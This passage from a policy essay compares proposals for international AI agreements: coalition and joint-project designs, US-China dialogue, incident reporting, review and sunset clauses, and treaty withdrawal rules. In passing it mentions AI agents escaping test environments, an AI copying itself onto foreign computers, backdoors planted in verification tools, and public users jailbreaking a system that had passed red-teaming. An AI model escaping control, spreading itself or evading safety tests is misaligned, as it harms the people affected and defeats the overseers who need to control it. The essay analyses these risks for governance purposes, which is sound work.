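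Amodei's tone may make the third step harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The writer concedes that the study tested the public rather than the leaders who would negotiate.

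### A democratic core with room for others

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes that democracies build the most powerful AI together and invite other states to buy a share. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to test.

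The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project without its approval. China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. Taiwan would not be a founder either, which is meant to make Chinese membership more likely. States that stayed out but also stopped training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and receive some of the benefits.

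MacAskill's argument for a group of democracies still applies if any one of them stops being democratic. Each founder would fear that another might use AI to dominate it, so each would demand checks on the rest. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and that the typical leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one particular leader is. The founders would hold one another to account even if voters and courts at home had stopped doing so. This is a considerable advantage over relying on the United States alone, since the agreement may outlast several changes of government.

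How well the checks would work depends on how votes are divided. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds. The nine founders together would have 67%, which is barely enough. The United States could block any major decision because the others would hold only 48%.

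If China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision alone, but it could with the eight smaller founders, since together they would have 38%. China and the United States together would have 75%, enough to outvote everyone else. MacAskill's main text guards against this by requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, for a major decision, but his draft treaty omits that requirement.

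Companies can also buy equity, but they get no votes. If they bought the entire 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then make major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The rule about founders therefore provides much of the restraint on the strongest member, and a negotiator for a smaller member should insist on it.

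MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. The United States dominated it at first. China joined in 1977, which is encouraging for a plan that starts with democracies and widens later. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system with its allies in 1971. Two satellite systems could coexist without much harm, but a rival AI project would defeat the purpose of an AI monopoly, which is to prevent a race.

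### The United States and China from the start

The MIRI draft makes the United States and China joint founders of the agreement for practical reasons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. As founders, the two could press almost every other state to join, and each would have the access needed to check on the other.

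The drawback is that China would have a large role in everyone's affairs. The Executive Council would decide only by consensus, and either founder could veto what the agreement's technical body recommends. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to report all the code and data to that body. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to attend the run and approve it in writing. A university in Brazil could lose a medium-sized project because an official in Beijing withheld a signature, and it would have no obvious court to appeal to.

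Mutual vetoes make the rules hard for either founder to weaken, but also hard to strengthen. The head of the technical body could lower a compute limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so one founder could restore the old limit by withholding approval. The Council must also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where one member suspects another of cheating. If the consensus rule applies to these inspections, a founder could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

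Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a six-stage path. It starts with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries do not negotiate limits or test ways to verify them until the third stage, and the full agreement follows in the fourth. The last two stages concern how to make superintelligence safe and then build it.

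| | Amodei's coalition (June 2026) | Forethought's project | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Democracies | The United States and eight allies | The United States and China |
| How China could join | By meeting the coalition's standards | By buying equity and accepting the rules | As a founder |
| China's power over the rules | None until it joins | At most 23% of equity, too little to block a major decision alone | A veto |
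| Frontier training | Continues, with mandatory testing | Moves into one joint project | Stops above 10²⁴ operations |

Much of the proposals' disagreement over China comes from their different purposes. A group that wants to stay ahead of China gains little by admitting it early, but one that wants everyone to stop has to include it. A halt that leaves out the second-strongest developer lasts only until that developer catches up.

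### Objections to a closed coalition and to any treaty

The dangers Amodei describes would also reach countries outside the coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He thinks a closed group could not see what was happening in places outside it where some of the risks arise, and would expect other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

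Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and to restrict them where necessary.

A defender of the coalition could reply that broad membership does not produce verification by itself. Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Ryan, who raises this case himself, concludes that work on designing verification should start early. The case also shows that even a highly accountable state can refuse inspection. MacAskill also worries that a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse a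 project led by the United Nations.

Ryan's point about legitimacy is stronger for some tasks than for others. Countries that face the risks have a good claim to help decide what counts as an incident or an adequate safety test. That alone does not justify giving each of them a veto over a compute limit or access to confidential inspection reports. Many countries have joined the nuclear treaty he admires, although it gives its members very unequal rights.

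China objects to regime type as a criterion for membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which would give China a forum that Washington does not lead.

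The state-run newspaper China Daily was blunter about Amodei's September plan. It said the American companies wanted to slow China's progress and please investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote. But it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone and welcomed the planned dialogue between them. Two Chinese government bodies have acknowledged that AI may escape human control.

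Outsiders cannot easily tell how far such statements guide policy, but China has complained consistently about exclusive clubs since 2023. Negotiators should probably expect it to reject any invitation that treats its political system as a defect to be corrected first.

Some sceptics doubt that any AI treaty is worth having. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and on that view any limit that slows America is a mistake. His conclusion follows only if a Chinese lead is more dangerous than an AI that nobody controls, and he and people such as Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about this.

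The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made a more general argument in 2020 about why arms control is so rare. Inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating can also reveal things that help a rival in a war, such as where weapons are and how to destroy them, so a state may sensibly refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. No agreement is possible when any inspection that would detect cheating would also expose too much. Data centres could easily be such a case, because an inspector who can confirm what the chips are doing may also learn how to sabotage them.

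Their argument allows for agreements whose checks reveal little and for those that need no inspection. It suggests that governments should examine how much each task exposes before deciding which states may take part in it.

### Safety work that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more powerful everywhere, or it could help the rival more than the government itself. It could expose secrets about weapons, networks or chips. The rival could also use its access to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that it can exploit later.

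They then apply these four risks to four kinds of work. The table summarises their assessment.

| Kind of work | Example | Main risk | How suitable for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A way to confirm how much compute a training run used | One side learns about the other's chips, or plants a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | More suitable |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | One side steers the standard to suit its own companies | More suitable |
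| Shared infrastructure | A computer cluster for safety research | One side uses the cluster to build dangerous systems | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | The tests reveal secrets or ways to make models perform better | Less suitable |

Safety work can leak capability, for example through evaluations. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers try to get the best performance out of it. One technique was to tell the model to think step by step, which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers later built this instruction into some products. A rival that learned such a technique in a joint test could use it on its own models.

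Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Partners researching verification can often limit themselves to confirming claims that both have already seen. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over one another's territory and take photographs, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing the danger of backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

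These ratings are judgements, and all the researchers work at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. The study is also about rivalry rather than accountability. Weak accountability adds a fifth risk, that a government may use the shared work against its own people. For instance, the suggested verification topics include methods for tracing where a picture or video came from, which could help the public spot fakes but could also help a security service find out who filmed a protest. A democracy might reasonably share its methods for measuring compute with China but be more careful about sharing these tracing methods.

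During the Cold War, the United States shared the basic designs of a safety technology, permissive action links, with its rival, the Soviet Union. These locks, which the United States developed in the early 1960s, prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. A Soviet weapon that went off by accident or in the hands of a rogue officer could have started a war, so safer Soviet weapons also protected Americans. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

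The United States did not have to trust the Soviet government much to share advice on securing nuclear weapons. If the Soviets ignored the advice, the Americans were no worse off, and if the Soviets used it, Soviet weapons became harder to misuse but no more destructive. Sharing became more difficult when it involved equipment as well as advice. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistan, which had accepted American help in guarding its nuclear arsenal after 2001, suspected that American-made parts in its warheads might contain a secret switch to disable them.

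AI has some close equivalents. An account of how agents escaped from a test environment, and what would have stopped them, could help a Chinese laboratory avoid the same accident without including any model weights. A method for making agents reliable enough to work unsupervised for days is a poorer candidate for sharing, because it would also make them more useful to an army. Before sharing a technique, a government could ask whether it would still want to share it if the recipient made full use of it and ignored the rest of the agreement.

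### The American-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials have so far attempted only the least demanding tasks. They met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue on AI, which required nothing of either side except attendance. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American export restrictions, and they issued no joint statement.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command systems. In its account, the White House mentioned only human control over the decision to use the weapons and the need for prudence with military AI. That wording would allow a program that advised a president on whether to launch, and perhaps also one that left him two minutes to accept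 its advice.

Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons, but neither has much reason to break it. A ruler who broke it would give up control of his most important decision, and autocrats tend to guard such powers closely. The promise can therefore hold without inspections or a penalty at home for breaking it. But as with any shallow commitment, keeping it is little evidence that a state would keep promises that demand more of it.

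The next step came after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The different names might only reflect diplomatic style, but they could also mean that the two sides expect to discuss different things.

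The obligations are slight. Each government has to keep a channel open and attend the next exchange. Neither has accepted inspections or a limit on training. As of early October, the November exchange had not yet taken place. China is also due to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen that month, so there may be news from the presidents.

Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident for the channel, how soon one must be reported, or whether companies must tell their government first. Bucknall and colleagues note that any reporting standard has to settle what information goes to whom and how serious an event must be to require a report. The attack on Hugging Face would be a useful test. It began inside an American company and the victim was another company, so under a narrow definition Washington would not have to tell Beijing anything. Washington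 might have to report it under a broader definition, since the same kind of swarm could have attacked a Chinese network.

The Chernobyl disaster shows how a secretive state can delay reporting an accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government admitted the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires prompt notice of any nuclear accident likely to affect other countries, and the Soviet Union signed it. Secretive governments are less tempted to hide a nuclear accident because other countries can detect the fallout. But an AI that has copied itself onto foreign computers may leave no trace that its victims recognise.

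Recipients of reports should therefore be careful about what they infer when none arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious incident in China in any month. If China promptly reports half of its incidents, a month without a report lowers the probability of an incident that month to about 5%. If it reports only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 9%.

Warnings need little trust if the recipient can check them. If Beijing reported that an escaped agent was exploiting a certain flaw in hospital software, American engineers could look for the flaw and repair it. Accepting an excuse requires much more trust. If an attack on an American power company came from Chinese computers, Beijing might say that an AI agent had acted on its own. That might be true, and believing it could prevent a dangerous retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.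 The United States would have the same difficulty persuading China, whose officials have reason to doubt any American denial.

Members could make such explanations easier to believe by agreeing beforehand on what evidence should accompany them. The reporting government might hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, shut down the computers involved and let foreign experts question the engineers. A weakly accountable government has no independent inquiry at home to confirm its account, so it would have to offer more evidence than an accountable one, possibly by opening a laboratory it would rather keep closed.

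A communication channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff who may share certain facts at any hour might survive a political quarrel better than one that needs a minister's approval each time. The two governments could test this with regular drills, which would show how long each side takes to reply and reveal little else.

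If the channel works, advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next request, since Scher and colleagues place it in the same early stage. A false notice would be easier to catch than an unreported accident, because each side already watches the other's data centres and could compare a declared run with the chips and electricity it can see from outside. A year of accurate notices would also be better evidence than a year of incident reports that a state would comply with a future compute limit, because both the notices and the limit concern large training runs.

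## Review dates, expiry and the conditions for loosening limits

Governments that agree on a compute limit will have to lower it as training methods improve. They may also want to raise it if safety research makes larger models acceptable, because the old limit would then needlessly hold back useful AI. They therefore need a way to review the limit, but each review gives a weakly accountable member another chance to demand a concession.

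An agreement can schedule review conferences, where the parties discuss how it is working. It can have a sunset clause, which ends the agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Or it can set a relaxation condition, something that must happen before the parties loosen a limit, such as an advance in safety research. The details vary between treaties, but the table shows the usual arrangement or, for relaxation conditions, a plausible one.

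| | Review conference | Sunset clause | Relaxation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes the review | The governments that look after the treaty, every few years | The members, before the expiry date | An expert body, when it thinks the members have met the condition |
| Evidence | Whatever the members raise, including inspection reports and complaints | The same, but the question is whether to renew | The results that the condition names, such as safety tests |
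| Who votes | All members, often by consensus | All members, or a majority if the treaty allows it | The expert body, the members or both |
| If nobody agrees | The agreement continues unchanged | The agreement ends | The limit stays |

### What happens when nobody agrees

A review conference can fail without any immediate effect on the treaty. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold one about every five years, and its final document needs unanimous approval. They last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences since then deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2022 Russia blocked consensus over references to the war in Ukraine, and in 2026 the United States and Iran clashed over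 Iran's nuclear programme, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*.

The 2026 negotiators had already cut the draft heavily, removing its concerns about North Korea's weapons and its call for new American-Russian arms talks, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, although experts told reporters that it had lost legitimacy.

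New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a sunset clause. It ran for ten years from 2011, and the two governments could extend it by up to five years. They extended it by the full five in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the limits ended automatically when the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no rule on how it ends generally ends only when all its parties consent. Negotiators who omit such a rule therefore adopt this default, whether or not they intend to.

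Suppose three states, A, B and C, have agreed to a compute limit. A and B are accountable democracies, while nobody can remove C's ruler. The three review the limit after five years, and each has a veto.

Under one version of a treaty between states A, B and C, a limit continues unless all three agree to end it. Suppose safety research has gone well, and A and B would each gain 10 from ending the limit. C would lose 2, because its companies are behind and the limit keeps the others from pulling further ahead. C refuses, so the limit stays. A and B could compensate C for its loss, but C could hold out for almost 20 instead of accepting 2, because A and B would still be slightly better off paying.

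Under the other version, the limit lapses unless all three renew it. This time the research has failed, and A and B would each lose 10 if the limit ended. C has prepared a large training run and expects to gain 2 if it ends. C refuses to renew, so the limit ends unless A and B pay it between 2 and 20 to sign.

A democracy could bargain the same way. But C's ruler can keep the payment for himself, and nobody at home can make him explain why he risked a disaster to get it. He may also want the agreement to continue because it gives him an excuse to monitor his scientists.

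C has the same bargaining power under both defaults, but a failure to agree may do much more damage under one than the other. Suppose that ending a necessary limit would do 100 units of harm and keeping an unnecessary one would do 10. If C is equally likely to block agreement in either case, continuing the limit by default is better whenever the chance that it is still needed exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would consider delay more harmful. If they put that harm at 50 units, the chance would have to exceed one third.

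Majority voting would take away C's veto, because A and B could end or renew the limit without C's consent. The default would still matter if no proposal won two votes, for instance if A wanted to keep the limit, B wanted to lower it and C wanted to remove it. C could also threaten to leave, which would be serious if the agreement could not work without C.

The members can also choose different defaults for different parts of the agreement. The compute limit could continue unless they voted to end it, and each state's seat on the body that sets the limit could lapse unless the others renewed it. C would then risk losing its seat if it obstructed the review. The United States and China would probably resist such a rule for their own seats.

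### Why states choose agreements that end

Many governments would want an end date even if they trusted one another. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a limited duration as insurance against events that states cannot foresee or control. Its model predicts that states will choose a limited duration more often when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less often when it is more burdensome.

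Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI limit will be worth 10 to it after the fifth year and a 30% chance that it will do 20 worth of harm. A permanent limit is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the limit expires after five years, the government can renew it only if it has turned out well, so the temporary limit is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Subtracting 2 for another round of negotiations leaves 5, which is still better than the permanent limit. But if the chance of a bad outcome is only 5%, the permanent limit is better, at 8.5 compared with 7.5 for the temporary one.

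The calculation assumes that the other members will renew when this government wants them to, but C might not. Still, time-limited agreements are common. In a random sample described in Koremenos' *The Continent of International Law*, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a finite duration.

Koremenos (2019) argues that, under certain common conditions, an end date is also what makes a commitment credible. A ruler who faces no penalty at home for breaking a promise might convincingly promise to keep a limit for five years if he expects it to suit him for that long, but he would have much more trouble convincing others that he would keep it forever.

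### How the nuclear treaty became permanent

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to have no expiry date when they drafted it in the 1960s. Switzerland objected that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. The negotiators compromised on a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

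The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specify what would happen if the conference on its extension decided nothing. Nigeria, a party to the treaty, and India, a non-party, told the United Nations in 1988 that it would expire in 1995. Graham, the general counsel of the American arms control agency, disagreed the following year in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, which he wrote in his own name. He argued that the conference could only decide how long to extend the treaty, and that the treaty would continue if the members boycotted the conference or failed to agree.

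The dispute was about bargaining power. If India and Nigeria were right, states that wanted faster disarmament could threaten to let the treaty lapse. If Graham was right, a deadlock would leave the nuclear powers with the permanent treaty they wanted.

The 1995 conference never had to settle the question. Its president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, describes the negotiations in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005), written with Randy Rydell. The members considered three proposals. A majority supported extending the treaty indefinitely. Mexico proposed an indefinite extension with a number of added measures. A group led by Indonesia wanted renewable 25-year periods, with a new extension conference at the end of each.

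Dhanapala thought a divisive vote would weaken the treaty, so he asked the members to agree only that a majority supported extending it indefinitely, and they did. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) records this majority and makes the treaty permanent.

In return, the nuclear powers accepted disarmament goals that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996, talks on a treaty about bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also strengthened the five-yearly reviews and called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), a Canadian ambassador described the aim as "permanence with accountability".

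The permanent extension was legally binding, but the disarmament goals and the stronger reviews were only political commitments. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, notes that many people have since argued that the extension depended on those commitments. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. They have not concluded a treaty on bomb material, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created. States that feel cheated can complain at review conferences, where any member can block the final document.

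Under Indonesia's proposal, the nuclear powers would have had to ask for another extension in 2020. The other members could then have demanded more disarmament, but perhaps without much leverage. Most of them would be less safe if the treaty ended and their neighbours could lawfully build nuclear weapons, so a threat to end it might not have been believable. The treaty might also have lapsed by accident, since its members could not agree on a final document in either 2015 or 2022.

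Members of an AI agreement could face a similar choice if its founders asked them to make it permanent. They would be wise to get any promised benefits or safeguards in binding form first, because a weakly accountable founder would have less reason to answer to anyone abroad without a renewal vote.

### Why a date is a poor measure of risk

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for better ways to decide when an AI limit should end by examining agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them has a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly cover how a member can leave before then.

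He then assessed possible conditions for loosening limits by four criteria. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has fallen even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. It should be verifiable, so that there is no doubt about whether the members have met it. It should also leave states enough freedom to change course and, ideally, have worked in an earlier treaty. The table gives his ratings.

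| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
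| Members set the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Everyone can verify that an expiry date has arrived, but the date doesn't depend on how dangerous AI has become. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, then in five years a training run of a given size will achieve what would take 243 times as much computing today. The limit would expire on the same day whether safety research had kept up with this or accomplished nothing.

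Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to end will prepare for that day, perhaps by buying chips and designing training runs in advance. An agreement meant to slow a race would then set one off when it expired. Graham describes a similar danger for the nuclear treaty, whose members would have felt pressure to be ready to acquire weapons as soon as it expired. An expiry date can also force a decision early, as when European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 shortly before their power to do so ran out.

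Measuring safety progress directly would be more accurate, but governments would have to agree on a measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the system was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limit too soon.

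Finke rates incidents as highly verifiable, which seems generous if a member censors its press. He worries that someone might cause incidents to keep the limit in place, but a secretive government could also hide its incidents until the others agreed to loosen the limit.

Another drawback of requiring a global AI project before loosening a limit is that any state named as a required participant can keep the limit in force by staying out.

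### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke assumes in his recommendation that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute and that they take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. He ranks accuracy first among his criteria, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. No single condition does well on all four, so he would give the members time to write a better one.

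The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for loosening its limits. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

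Finke's idea of settling details later comes from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops so quickly, he would set the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

The weak point is that the limit ends by default if members do not agree. Every member would have to accept the conditions, and the extension also needs agreement, so C could reject each draft for five years, then refuse the extension and let the limit end. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely. The treaty could also make the two-year extension automatic, so that blocking every draft would not end the limit after five years. But that would only postpone the problem by two years, and a government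 that feared being trapped might not sign.

### Two other ways to start a review

The draft treaty in Forethought's plan for a joint AI project is an interim arrangement. Its members must replace it within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If they built AGI in 2043, they would have only two years to replace it.

An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee. If the project's general voting rule applied, the United States could use its majority to choose the committee alone.

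The draft also has no fallback if the members cannot agree on a replacement. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which the project is modelled, had one. Its 1964 interim agreement stayed in force until 1973, when a permanent agreement replaced it and gave the United States less voting power. If the AI project followed that example, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every alternative. Five years may also be too long, because according to the same plan there is a serious possibility that AI will improve enormously within one year.

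*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with no expiry date. Models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would need audits. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise this threshold. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

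This would leave safer projects alone and avoid ending every limit on the same date, but it would require better tests than anyone has. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues therefore suggest that institutes could also demand a safety case, in which a developer uses several kinds of evidence to show that the risk is below an agreed level.

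The proposal does not make clear whether a project can continue while the institutes are undecided. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so indecision would stop the project. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, so indecision would let the project continue. With weak tests and several institutes, indecision could be common.

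An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the other members would have to accept its results. In a weakly accountable state, the institute answers to the government that wants the model, so foreign experts would need to take part in the tests or repeat them.

### Reviews triggered by falling accountability

None of these plans provides for a review when a member's own institutions weaken. Forethought's project comes closest, since its members can vote by a two-thirds majority on whether an outside country is "in good standing". But a country meets the criteria if it has not trained large models without permission or attacked a member, so a government could close its courts and remain in good standing.

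A simple rule could require members to hold a review whenever a country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by more than 0.1 in a year. The United States would have faced a review after its score fell in 2025, but China, at 0.04, could never fall far enough to trigger one. A minimum score of 0.3 would instead put China and the Gulf monarchies under review from the day they joined, while the United States, now at 0.57, could lose almost half its score without triggering one.

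The index also has practical weaknesses as a legal trigger. A government could intimidate the experts who rate it if their ratings affected its rights. V-Dem publishes each year's scores only in the following year. It re-estimates past scores with each release, so a decline that prompted a review might later look smaller.

Members could instead name specific events, such as a coup, a cancelled election or a government's refusal to obey its highest court. These are quicker to observe, but someone still has to decide whether an event counts. In 2021 the African Union suspended Mali and Guinea after coups but not Chad, where the army had installed the late president's son. In the European Union, a member can lose its vote only if all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other from such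 a finding, and neither lost its vote.

A panel of judges or retired inspectors from several countries could decide more independently whether an event had occurred. All members except the state concerned could then vote on the response. More frequent inspections and a temporary loss of access to other members' confidential reports would usually be better than expulsion, after which the state would no longer have to obey the limits or admit inspectors. These measures could begin automatically and continue until a majority voted to lift them, so the state's allies could not prevent them by blocking a decision.

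Many governments would still refuse, including China, which objects to regime type as a criterion for membership. An American administration would probably not let foreign academics or judges decide whether its institutions had decayed, and smaller states might fear that rivals would use the trigger to embarrass them. A government planning to weaken its courts would have the strongest reason to object, but it could give any of these arguments instead.

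Members might accept a narrower trigger, limited to the institutions the agreement relies on. A review could begin if a government dismissed the head of its AI safety institute without explanation, prosecuted an engineer who had spoken to inspectors, or barred its staff from answering the incident line. This trigger would miss much of what happens when a country becomes less free. But it would apply equally to China and the United States, and neither would have to accept a foreign judgment of its political system.

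## Exit clauses and notice periods

A member of an AI agreement would want to leave quickly and lawfully if it discovered that a partner was using its new chips to hunt dissidents, or that a country outside the agreement was about to overtake all the members that kept to its limit. A withdrawal clause allows this, but the untrusted partner can use the same clause. It could collect chips and technical help for three years, give notice, and keep most of what it had gained.

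Negotiators usually accept the risk of withdrawal because many governments would not sign without a way out. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such clauses might attract members. A state can protect itself by leaving if others leave or circumstances change, and a long notice period makes it harder for any member to exploit the rest by leaving suddenly. The option to leave protects states less well in an AI agreement, because a departing member may take with it chips and skills that it could not have obtained alone, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty can pollute more only from then on.

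A secret breach may also be worse than a lawful exit. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) distinguishes leaving a treaty from breaching it. A state that leaves announces its plans and exposes itself to scrutiny, whereas a state that breaches can pretend to comply. When a closed government announces its exit, the other members learn something that inspectors might have taken years to find. If those members make lawful exit too painful, a ruler who wants to escape the limits has more reason to cheat in secret.

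### The default rules

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for leaving and suspending treaties. China and Russia are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

| Article | Situation | What a member of an AI agreement could do | Main difficulty |
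|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | The treaty has an exit clause, or every party consents | Leave on those terms | One party can withhold consent |
| 56 | The treaty has no rule on leaving or ending | Perhaps leave after 12 months' notice | Members may dispute whether the right exists |
| 60 | Another member commits a material breach | Suspend some or all of its own duties | It has to show that the breach happened |
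| 62 | Circumstances have changed fundamentally | Leave or suspend, in rare cases | The parties must not have foreseen the change |

Under Article 56, a state has no right to leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Lawyers could argue either way about a compute limit. A government that wanted to leave would point out that arms control treaties usually permit withdrawal. The others would reply that a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe makes little sense if anyone can drop it. Negotiators can avoid this argument by including an exit clause.

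Article 60 concerns a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run far above the limit would qualify, but a late incident report probably would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party can end or suspend it. In a larger treaty, the other parties must agree unanimously to end it, so one ally of the violator can block termination. But a single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Breaching a compute limit fits that description well, because each state holds back only if the others do. If China trained a forbidden model, Japan could stop observing the limit without the other parties' consent, although it might not have enough chips to benefit.

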